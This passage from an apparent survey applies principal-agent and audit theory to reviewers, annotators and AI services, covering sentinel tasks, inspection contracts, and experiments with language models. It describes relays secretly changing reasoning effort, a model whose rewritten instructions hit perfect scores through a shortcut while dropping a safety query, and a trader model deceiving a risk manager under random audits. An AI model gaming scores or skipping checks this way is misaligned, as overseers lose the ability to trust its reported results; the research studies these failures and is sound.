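rate of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

A harsher r_M therefore reduces auditing but doesn't change the solver's behaviour, which depends on the auditor's rewards. With a catch worth 10, an audit cost of 1 and no charge for false alarms, the solver gives good answers 90% of the time. A charge of 5 per false alarm lowers that to 60%, because the auditor is then willing to audit only if bad answers are more common.

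Models that learn gradually may never settle at these rates. Agarwal and colleagues show that behaviour near the equilibrium generally doesn't converge to it, so they keep changing the rewards during training. A controller tries eight sets of rewards and favours those that have recently produced the best results.

An experiment on programming problems used a 7-billion-parameter open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, as both solver and auditor. The solver could write code or decline, and the auditor could submit a test meant to break the code. With changing rewards, wrong solutions fell from 62% to 29% of all responses, including refusals. They stayed near 60% with either of two fixed reward schemes and when the solver trained alone.

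The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than these figures suggest. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once and didn't vary the penalty to see whether auditing fell. On a separate set of 400 problems, wrong solutions were again least common with changing rewards, at 57%, compared with 84% under the better-known fixed scheme of rewarding correct answers. But the solver trained with changing rewards also declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall.

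### Contracts that give the principal a reason to audit

A principal that can't commit to audits can still commit to payments that make it want to audit. In the third chapter of his thesis, Khalil studies an agent whose work usually turns out well with effort and always turns out badly without it. The principal sees the result and can investigate a bad one. If it finds that the agent was idle, it pays nothing.

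The principal gets more effort by paying *more* for a bad result. Suppose effort succeeds 80% of the time and an investigation costs 0.5. If the agent receives 1 for a bad result, the principal has little to gain from investigating, and the agent works 83% of the time. If the agent receives 5, the agent works 98% of the time. Khalil finds that the best contract can pay more for a bad result than for a good one when the good result is worth much more and investigations are cheap. He assumes that an idle agent never succeeds. With a base success rate of 0.99, an idle reviewer gets almost every answer right, so the principal would have to investigate good results too.

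*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil 1997) studies a supplier who may exaggerate its costs. The principal can audit after production but cannot commit to doing so in advance. To give itself a reason to audit, it orders more than the efficient amount from a supplier who reports high costs, because a lie about a larger order involves more money. It also audits more often than it would if it could commit, yet some suppliers still lie.

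These principals can't offer extra pay for passing an inspection, because Khalil assumes that the principal can hide what it finds and so would report only bad news. If both sides can verify that an inspection took place and what it found, a simpler contract removes the problem. Fallah and Jordan describe a 1991 result by Jost, in which the principal either inspects or pays the agent what the inspection would have cost. In the running example, the principal could pay 1 for a review that passes inspection, nothing for one that fails, and 1.50 for one it didn't inspect. A good review then costs 1.50 with or without an inspection, so the principal gains nothing by skipping it, and the reviewer works.

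But the principal gives up the savings from rare audits. If it inspects only half the time, it has to pay 2 for a pass and 2.50 for an uninspected review. In this example it does best to inspect every time. Saig and colleagues prove that their model always has a best contract if the principal can't commit to inspection probabilities, but generally has none if it can. They also prove that random inspection never costs more than a fixed inspection plan, and find cases where it costs less even without commitment.

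### A separate auditor

Another solution is to assign audits to someone who doesn't benefit from skipping them. An outside auditor who receives 0.60 for each completed inspection that costs 0.50 will keep inspecting even if every reviewer works. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows for income tax that a government can do as well as with full commitment by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly known totals. The government could not do as well by committing itself directly to the same totals.

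Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, finds that the principal benefits from delegating monitoring to a supervisor, even one who is no better at it than the principal. Delegation gives the principal finer control over incentives and makes some pay schemes credible that otherwise wouldn't be. Collusion between supervisor and agent weakens the second benefit.

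An auditor and an idle reviewer can both gain by colluding. Suppose the auditor receives 3 for reporting the reviewer, who then loses 10. Both are better off if the reviewer pays the auditor 6 to keep quiet. To rule this out, the principal has to pay the auditor at least 10 per report, and if it doubles the penalty, it has to double this reward too. The auditor may then accuse diligent reviewers, so the principal needs evidence that others can check. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) shows that an auditor whose independence is easily compromised can be useless, even when the penalties for fraud are very stiff.

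Somebody also has to check the auditor. For American companies, this was mostly the job of other accounting firms until a 2002 law gave it to a public board. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares simplified versions of the two systems. In one, the overseer knows nothing about a particular audit but commits in advance to how thoroughly it will check. In the other, it can't commit, but it gets a private hint about whether the audit failed. The hint helps the overseer direct its checks at bad audits, which makes the auditor more careful. The informed overseer does better if and only if the hint is informative enough. Commitment has more of an advantage when checks are more expensive, because an overseer that can't commit becomes reluctant to follow up its suspicions.

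### Public draws and reputation

The principal can also let a public random draw decide which audits take place, as Truebit does with its forced errors. For inspections after the fact, it could use lottery numbers announced once the work is finished. Sentinels are harder to handle this way because they must be among the drafts before the reviewer starts reading. The principal could give a third party the bonus money and a sealed list of the sentinels, to be opened when the batch is done. If the third party keeps any unspent money, the principal has no reason to plant too few sentinels.

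When the agent has private information, the random draw may also need to hide information from the principal. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), the agent reports to a mediator, who picks a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report. In general, this works better than letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts.

Without any of these devices, the principal may still keep its promise to protect its reputation. Reviewers can notice missing sentinels because sentinels pay a bonus. At a 5% sentinel rate, a diligent reviewer earns the bonus on 4.5% of tasks and has only about a 5% chance of going 65 tasks without one. Suppose the reviewer stops reading for good at that point. At p = 0.99, a principal that plants no sentinels gains 2.90 per task until then, or about 190 in total. It then loses the 5.10 per task that honest auditing would have brought. Honest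 auditing is therefore better for the principal if it expects to need more than about 37 tasks after the reviewer stops reading.

Rare audits make reputation much less effective. With a sentinel rate of 0.05% and a bonus of 5,000, the reviewer needs about 6,700 tasks without a bonus to become equally suspicious, and the principal has to expect about 2,600 more tasks after that for honesty to be profitable. Reputation is even less effective when audits only punish, because a diligent agent never sees any sign of them.

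### The wage that keeps a long-term worker honest

In a long relationship, the agent also has something to lose. In 1984 Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the wage that stops workers from shirking when the only penalty is dismissal. Suppose the reviewer earns w per draft, and reading it takes effort worth 1. On each draft, the job ends for some unrelated reason with probability s, and an idle reviewer is caught and dismissed with probability g. If the reviewer would earn nothing elsewhere and doesn't discount the future, the job is worth about (w − 1)/s to a reviewer who works.

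Idling on one draft saves 1 and risks losing the job with probability g. The reviewer therefore works if g(w − 1)/s is at least 1, or

w ≥ 1 + s/g.

Shapiro and Stiglitz's general version includes what the worker could expect elsewhere and adds the interest rate to s. With s = 0.1%, the wage is 1.10 if the principal catches an idle reviewer on one draft in 100, 2 if it catches one in 1,000, and 11 if it catches one in 10,000. The wage is finite for any positive detection rate and grows without limit as that rate approaches zero.

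If the principal detects idleness only through errors that get out, g is proportional to 1 − p, and the wage fails in the same way as outcome pay. Dismissal must also leave workers worse off, which it would not do if every employer paid this wage and workers could find an equally good job the next day. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that unemployment makes the threat of dismissal work.

### Random or periodic inspections

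If an inspection reveals only what the agent is doing that day, the agent shouldn't be able to predict when it will happen. A reviewer who knows that the principal inspects every tenth week can idle for the other nine. If the principal instead inspects each week with probability 10%, the reviewer risks being caught in any week they idle.

Predictable inspections are better for tracking something that changes slowly, such as the condition of a machine. If the machine breaks at a random time, inspections every ten weeks will discover this about five weeks later on average. An independent 10% chance of inspection each week takes about ten weeks, because some gaps between inspections are very long. Cetemen and colleagues summarise a 2020 paper by Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz as showing that periodic reviews can be best if the principal mainly needs information, and random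 inspections if it mainly needs to motivate the agent. A principal that cannot commit to its audits has a further reason to prefer a fixed schedule, since everyone can see whether the inspector came on schedule.

An agent who can count inspections knows when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. Suppose there is one inspection for two weeks. The agent gains 1 from one undetected violation and loses 1 if caught, while the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from one it catches. If the inspector cannot commit to a strategy in advance, it inspects in the first week with probability 1/3, the agent breaks the rules that week with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average.

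If the inspector can commit to the same probability, or one slightly higher, the agent obeys the rules in the first week and breaks them in the second only if the inspection has already been used. The inspector's average loss falls to 1/3. In the general game, too, the agent obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

### A customer who may leave at any time

Customers of AI services usually promise even less than these principals, because they can cancel whenever they like. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, study a customer who pays for a good model but can't see whether the provider is using a cheaper one. The customer commits to a payment for every possible record of successes and failures and pays on leaving, but the provider doesn't know when that will be.

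They show that two obvious contracts can fail. Their main example uses success rates and costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on tasks such as fixing software bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of 50 tasks at a total cost of $27.03, or about $0.54 per task. The cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 50% at a total cost of $8.05, or about $0.16 per task.

- **Pay per success.** If the customer leaves after the first success, the provider receives exactly one payment whichever model it uses. Reaching that success costs $0.89 on average with Opus and $0.32 with Sonnet, so the provider uses Sonnet however large the payment is. This happens whenever the ratio of the costs is higher than the ratio of the success rates.
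- **Pay for unbroken success.** As with the classifier, paying only for a perfect record gives the lowest average pay if the number of tasks is fixed. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, the record always contains a failure and the provider never gets paid. It uses the cheaper model to reduce its losses.

In a contract that works, the customer computes how many times likelier the record is with the cheap model than with the good one. With the Claude figures, each success multiplies this likelihood ratio by 0.82 and each failure multiplies it by 1.28. On leaving, the customer pays a fixed amount if the ratio is at most 1 and nothing otherwise. The ratio is at most 1 here when at least 56% of the tasks succeeded.

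Velasevic and colleagues prove that this contract has the smallest possible maximum payment. For each exit rule the customer might use, they divide the extra cost of the good model by the total variation distance between the records the two models produce. The payment has to equal the largest of these ratios. This is the earlier condition M ≥ c/D, applied to the worst exit rule.

To compare the contracts in a small case, suppose the good model costs 1 per task and succeeds 75% of the time, the cheap one is free and succeeds 25% of the time, and the customer stays for at most two tasks. There are four possible exit rules. The table gives the provider's average profit with the good model, then with the cheap one.

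| Customer leaves | 2 per success | Unbroken success only: 2 after one task, 4 after two | Anytime contract: 4 if ratio is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one task | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.00, 1.00 |
| After two tasks | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1.75, 1.75 |
| After a success, or after two tasks | 0.63, 0.88 | 0.25, 0.50 | 2.50, 1.75 |
| After a failure, or after two tasks | 0.88, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.25 | 1.25, 1.00 |

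The first two contracts work if the customer stays for a set number of tasks, but fail if the customer may leave after a success. The anytime contract works under all four rules. The number of exit rules grows extremely fast with the number of tasks, so Velasevic and colleagues find the worst one by working backwards from the last task. This takes little computation when tasks either pass or fail.

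This contract is also risky for the provider. With the Claude figures, a customer who leaves after the first failure pays only if at least two successes came before it, so an honest provider would go unpaid 63% of the time. Velasevic and colleagues let the customer raise the cutoff from 1 to 1/α, which guarantees that an honest provider goes unpaid with probability at most α, whatever the exit rule. The maximum payment then has to be larger, and larger still if the customer can stay longer.

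This protection is very weak if the customer can leave after a single task. One failure raises the ratio only to 1.28, so with a higher cutoff the customer would pay after one task whatever the result, and no payment would get the provider to use Opus. That rules out any α below 0.78. But the theory allows each step to be a batch of tasks, and a provider could get better protection by selling larger batches, because a larger batch provides more evidence before the customer can leave.

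The customer also needs to know both models' success rates to compute the likelihood ratio. Velasevic and colleagues replace the ratio with a running bet against the provider's advertised success rate of 0.61. The auditor starts with a total of 1 and, for each task, multiplies the running total by 1 + λ(0.61 − result), where λ is the stake and the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A stake of about 0.46 reproduces the likelihood ratio exactly, and nearby stakes raise the required payment only a little. The auditor can therefore run the check without knowing the cheap model's success rate, but setting the right payment still requires the success rates and costs of both models.

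Another test used a contract designed to make the provider use Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a 72% success rate, instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 54%, for up to 25 tasks. The same contract also made Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than every other Claude model on the leaderboard. This isn't guaranteed in general. In a simulated example, a contract that deterred one cheap model failed to deter some less accurate ones.

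These tests calculate what a profit-maximizing provider would do, and no real provider or customer took part. The success rates are also uncertain. With 50 tasks, an 11-point gap like the one between Opus and Sonnet could easily be due to chance, and the required payment depends heavily on that gap. The contract assumes the customer reports results honestly. A customer who judges the work alone can avoid paying by recording a few successes as failures, so the two sides need a test both can check.

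## What happens when people and AI systems face these contracts?

The tests of anytime contracts calculated what a profit-maximizing provider would do. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) bought answers from sellers with real money at stake. These sellers, called relays, pass customers' requests on to model developers. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting. At higher settings, the model writes more reasoning before it answers, and the customer usually pays for that reasoning. A relay can save money by secretly lowering the setting if it charges a flat fee, or earn more by secretly raising it if it charges by the token. The customer can't easily check, because the relay controls the reported token counts and can delay an answer to make it seem to have taken more work.

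The test therefore relies only on the quality of the answers. An auditor sends the relay a new puzzle twice, in random order, once at the paid setting and once at a low one. If the relay cheats by treating both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The auditor starts with a score of 1, raises it when the paid-setting answer is better and lowers it when the low-setting answer is better, using a formula that keeps a cheating relay's score at 1 on average. A cheating relay has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the score at which the auditor certifies it. Seven wins in a row for the paid setting give a score of about 32, but six give only 18, so the audits that Zhang and colleagues report as certified after six pairs fell slightly short of their own standard.

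Of 89 audits run on seven relays, 20 failed. In 9 of these the relay seemed to run paid requests at lower effort, and in 11 it seemed to run cheap requests at higher effort. One relay passed all 20 of its audits, while each of the others failed at least one. So sellers change hidden effort in both directions that their pay would encourage. A more direct test of the theory would compare each relay's billing with the direction of its violations. Seven relays are also too few to show how common the practice is. An honest relay might occasionally fail too, because the gap in accuracy between two settings of the same model ranged from 7 to 26 points across four dates. In a controlled test, though, every honest service passed and only 3.7% of the downgraded ones did.

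The auditors could test only 20 of the 27 models at a reasonable cost. Another, Claude Fable 5.2, would have cost over $10 per audit. The other six gave almost the same pattern of right and wrong answers at low and high effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, got the same result at both settings in 29 of 30 pairs. If effort changes the result at most once in 30 questions, a bonus for a single right answer has to be at least 30 times the cost of the effort. The customer loses little by not getting the effort on puzzles like these. The loss could be larger on work such as legal advice, which benefits from more reasoning but is hard to score, and neither this test nor outcome pay would help there.

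### People who check good software

The theory predicts that reviewers make less effort as software improves unless their pay rises. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed 44 résumés and judged the applicants' mathematical ability with the help of higher- or lower-quality AI. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because the data came from an international test of adult skills, according to Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*.

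Recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the weaker one. Big Think reports that they spent less time on each résumé and followed the AI's recommendations blindly, while the others stayed more alert and improved as they went along. Better software can also lead to worse results in the running example. A diligent reviewer whose software is right 90% of the time delivers right answers 98% of the time, while an idle reviewer whose software is right 97% of the time delivers them 97% of the time.

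The experiment is good evidence that better AI can reduce effort, but weaker evidence about why. The recruiters may have worked out that checking was no longer worth the trouble, or they may have trusted the AI too much. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to vary the pay as well as the AI. If recruiters were responding to incentives, a large enough bonus should bring their effort back.

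Research on visual search suggests a third explanation. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, as in an X-ray of a suitcase. Their subjects missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In a later study, newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

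This undermines the running example's assumption of a constant catch rate d. If d falls from 0.93 to 0.70 as the base success rate rises to 0.99, the bonus for a right answer has to be about a third larger than if d stayed at 0.93. But some of the misses are due to haste. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous response.

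Airports already use a kind of sentinel task. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. This lets the airport measure each screener's catch rate and makes targets less rare. Wolfe and his colleagues found in the laboratory that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection after targets became rare again. Planted errors may therefore help reviewers notice real ones, even when reviewers earn no bonus for catching the planted ones. It is harder to show that planted images help airports catch real weapons, because real weapons are so rare.

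### Planted questions for paid annotators

People who label data for AI developers often compare two answers and say which is better. Checking their work against an expert's is a weak incentive when people reasonably disagree. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer the first answer and 40% the second. Two careful people then agree 52% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin agrees with a careful person 50% of the time. The effort gain is only 0.02, so a bonus for matching the expert would have to be 50 times the cost of effort. If 95% of careful people prefer the first answer, the effort gain is about 0.4 and the bonus falls to about 2.5 times the cost of effort.

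In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) look for test questions that have clear answers and resemble ordinary questions. They rank candidate questions by how confident an AI model is about which answer people would prefer. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with people's choices more than 90% of the time on the 10% of questions it was most confident about. Choosing questions this way saves experts' time but may make the test too easy, since the questions the model is most confident about probably need the least thought.

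They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each. Two of the nine were test questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. The test questions looked like the others for 45 people, while for the remaining 45 the same two questions also contained an instruction saying which answer to select.

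| Test questions | Accuracy on the other seven: passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven: failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained the instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful annotators from careless ones slightly better, as the theory predicts for sentinels that are harder to recognize. But with only seven ordinary questions per person, the four-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of at least about five points, so chance alone could easily produce it. The comparison also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it and people who pass a test may already be more careful. An experiment on the incentive itself would need a group with the same test questions and no bonus.

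Liu and colleagues' theoretical result is more worrying for a principal who plans to solve the problem with more questions. The risk of misjudging a good annotator would shrink exponentially with the number of questions if effort were fixed, but annotators adjust their effort to the test. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 80, someone who could get 95% right can reduce their effort until they get 88% right and still pass more than 99% of the time. To prevent this, the principal has to move the pass mark close to the annotator's expected score, where luck has a large effect on who passes.

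The variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 50 to 100 questions cuts it by about a third, and going from 100 to 10,000 cuts it only by a factor of about 14. Variance costs the principal money only if the annotator is risk averse, so this result doesn't apply to the reviewer in the running example.

In a companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that pay in proportion to measured quality does better than a pass mark. The principal's loss from not seeing effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the fastest rate possible for any contract when effort can take any value. But proportional pay gives the principal less control over the quality the annotator chooses. If the annotator has only a few separate effort levels, the loss under a pass mark shrinks exponentially, as Frick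 and colleagues found. A reviewer who can only read or skip a draft is therefore a favourable case for pass marks.

### Does monitoring discourage people who would have worked anyway?

The theory assumes everyone is willing to idle when they gain from it. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002) at a company that asks for donations by phone. They varied how closely the company monitored its callers, who kept working under their usual managers. The study covered 768 employees, according to *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

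In a study by Nagin and colleagues, a significant fraction of employees cheated more when monitoring fell, as the theory predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond at all. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, the difference in response between the two groups was 78%, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones. Employees who took advantage tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. This doesn't prove that fair treatment prevents cheating, since people who are inclined to cheat may also be inclined to complain. But the study took place in a real, continuing job, so it is stronger evidence on monitoring than most laboratory work.

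Workers who would make the effort anyway weaken a principal's case for a contract. In the running example at p = 0.99, a review saves 8 on average, and sentinel tasks with a bonus of 50 cost about 2.6 per ordinary draft. If about two-thirds of reviewers would read the drafts anyway, the contract's gain from the others no longer covers its cost. At p = 0.9, a review saves 80, and the contract covers its cost unless about 97% would read anyway.

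Monitoring could also make willing people less willing. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), one player received 120 points and could transfer any number of them to a principal, who received double. The principal could first impose a minimum transfer. When the minimum was 5 or 10, players gave less on average than when there was no minimum. Many who would have given generously resented the distrust and gave less, which outweighed the extra points from selfish players. With a minimum of 20, the gain from selfish players was larger than the loss.

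Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the two milder versions four times, with a total of 476 subjects. Like the original study, they found that control reduces some people's generosity, but the effect was usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. Their results largely conflict with the original study's, and a principal should probably give theirs more weight because they had four separate samples. The telephone study is consistent with their results. If monitoring had been suppressing a lot of goodwill, reducing it should have improved the callers' conduct, but the study reported more cheating or no change. It doesn't show how years of close monitoring would affect morale.

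A weak contract is riskier than either a strong one or none. At a sentinel rate of 5%, with clean controls, a bonus of 50 adds 1 to a reviewer's expected pay for reading a draft. A reviewer who used to read for the satisfaction of doing the job well may find the tests so annoying that reading now takes effort worth 0.5. This reviewer still reads for a bonus of 50, but a bonus of 20 adds only 0.4, so the reviewer stops. The principal then loses a reviewer who would have read without the contract, and the smaller bonus is not enough to make unwilling reviewers read.

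### Language models with payoffs in their instructions

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests whether an AI agent starts making an effort at the point where the theory says it should. Two agents each have to choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying a query cost k. An agent who pays also gives up a reward of 0.35 for working on its own task. If it does pay, the team wins a prize worth 1 in total, of which the agent gets a share α. The query is therefore worthwhile for the agent only if

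α ≥ 0.35 + k.

With a query cost of 0.10, for example, the agent should start paying for the query at a share of 0.45, although, whatever the share, the prize is worth more than the 0.45 it costs. The experimenter scripted the partner's behaviour so that nothing else affected the choice, and collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models at nine query costs. Three models switched close to the predicted share. The table shows how often they paid for the query near that share, with 405 decisions in each cell.

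| Model | Query loses the agent 0.05 | Agent breaks even | Query gains the agent 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, paid for the query more than half the time at every cost and share in the experiment. Both identified the better-paid option correctly in every comprehension test, so they could do the arithmetic. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying was against its own interest, and in explaining its choices it sometimes acknowledged the loss but put the other agent's safety first. Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3% of such cases, compared with 14.8% just below the threshold. It apparently helped more often when helping cost it more, which the theory can't explain.

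Fable 5 behaved very differently without a scripted partner. When copies of it played the whole game, it paid for the query 55.6% of the time when the query was free and 5.6% when it cost 0.15. Its generosity in the controlled test therefore doesn't predict its behavior in a less controlled setting.

A second experiment illustrates why pay for results can't induce a check if something easier produces the same results. An automatic method repeatedly rewrote the models' instructions to raise the team's score. With the new instructions, Muse's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100% while its use of the query fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, so a principal who saw only these scores would have wrongly concluded that Muse had become perfectly diligent. In this version of the game, the option with the highest listed value was always the unsafe one, and the instructions told Muse to pick the second highest.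 Success fell to 12.5% when the experimenter made the unsafe option independent of the listed values, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one.

The remedy resembles a good set of sentinel tasks. The experimenter trained the instructions on groups of cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so no shortcut could solve them all. A query earned credit only if it improved the result in every case in the group. Muse and Opus then used the query and succeeded regardless of how the unsafe options related to the listed values.

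### Audits that a model may not need

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested random audits with two copies of GPT-4.1, one playing a trader and the other a risk manager. The trader proposes a trade and makes claims about its risks, and gains V if the manager approves. If an audit exposes a false claim, the trader loses L. Leaving aside the small cost of writing the claims, lying doesn't pay if

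probability of detection ≥ V/(V + L).

The experimenters audited 30% of proposals, with 200 proposals in each of five runs. To deter lying, the probability of detection has to be at least one-third when V = 1 and L = 2, and at least two-thirds when V = 2 and L = 1. A self-interested trader should therefore lie when that helps in both cases, and has a stronger incentive to do so in the second. Yet only 0.2% of approved trades broke the rules in the first case and 0.4% in the second. The share also stayed below 1% without any audits.

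Bańka and Chudziak conclude that random checks deter deception, but their results fit better with a trader that rarely lied to get approval even without checks. Claims did help trades get approved, because the risk manager rejected most borderline trades that came without any and approved more than 96% of those that came with them.

### Algorithms that learn the contract

Sreenivas and Larson tested a different prediction, about the share of the reward at which an agent switches from a cheap language model to a better one. Their agent was a learning algorithm that tried combinations of model and token budget and tracked which paid best at each share. It trained for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each, on mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

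In ten pairings of models, the theory predicted a switch from one model to the other, and the algorithm learned to switch at a share within 16% of the predicted one. For Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on the mathematics problems, it switched at 0.409 instead of the predicted 0.367. In four other pairings, the theory predicted that one model would always be better, and the algorithm learned to use that model. A second algorithm, acting as the principal, tried 21 shares against the trained agent and settled close to the theoretical best.

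The close match is partly built in, because Sreenivas and Larson gave the agent's algorithm the mathematical form of the theory's payoff to speed up its learning, and chose the token costs so that most pairings would have a switch. The results still show that a curve with few parameters describes these models' accuracy well enough to predict a profit-maximizing agent's choices, but they are much weaker evidence about how a language model would choose. When Sreenivas and Larson asked a stronger language model to decide, its choice of model broadly matched the theory, but its choice of token budget didn't.

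### When the incentive is only a sentence

Many people try to get better work from language models by telling them that a lot depends on it. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, compared this with changing the resources a model can use. The experiment ran 60 tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, under four conditions, for 240 runs in all. Half of the runs included a message that the agent's "bonus and continued employment" depended on success. Separately, half used a small model with a budget of 1,200 thinking tokens and a single attempt. In the other half, Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with 3,000 tokens, checked every answer, and allowed a second try when an answer was wrong.

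The message had no detectable effect. The small model succeeded on 90.0% of tasks without it and 86.7% with it, a difference of two tasks (p = 0.62). The extra resources raised success to 100% with or without the message, and from 60% to 100% on the calendar tasks. But they multiplied the cost by 4.8, and the value per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the message. Su ran each combination only once, and nearly all the errors came in the 15 calendar tasks, so the message had little room to improve results on the other tasks. The message also gave the model no numbers, which may matter because the models that faced different audit rules responded strongly only when they saw the expected payoffs.

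The gain from extra resources does not show that the model responded to an incentive, because a stronger model with more tokens and a second try would do better even if rewards had no effect on it. Su's larger simulation of 3,000 tasks per run can't settle the question either, because its simulated agent is designed to respond to incentives.

### What it means for a language model to respond to an incentive

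Su requires an incentive to meet three conditions: the principal can set it and the agent can observe it before acting, it depends on a verified result, and it changes what the agent can do or what it receives. Telling a person about a bonus and then paying it meets all three. Telling a language model about a bonus that nobody will pay does not meet them all, and Su notes that "we cannot pay a language model".

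GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior is harder to interpret. Its payoffs were numbers that depended on the result, but the model had no use for them. It worked out which action had the higher number and took it, following the objective in its instructions. This shows that it can calculate what a self-interested agent would do and act accordingly, but not that it would slack off if nobody described the payoffs, as an unpaid reviewer might. Fable 5 was given the same numbers and mostly ignored them.

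Rewards during training work differently because they change the model itself, so its behaviour can persist when nobody mentions a payoff. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, for example, the solver's tendency to decline programming problems carried over to new ones. The theory may predict the behaviour such training produces, but the reward works by making some responses more likely, whether or not the model ever reasons about the reward.

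A reasonable test in either case is to change only the size of the stake and see whether behaviour changes where the theory predicts. Three models passed this test when choosing between the query and the local reward. Su's comparison of resources is not such a test because it also changed the model and the number of attempts, among other things.

The theory applies most directly to companies such as relays and model providers, which have costs and receive payments in the ordinary sense even if every answer comes from a machine.

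A principal that runs the model itself can often avoid the problem, since it can set the token budget and read the bill. It still can't see whether the model used those tokens to check the draft or just to agree with it. Planted errors can still measure the catch rate d. If d is too low, the principal can't fix it with a larger bonus, but it can change the instructions, the training or the model.
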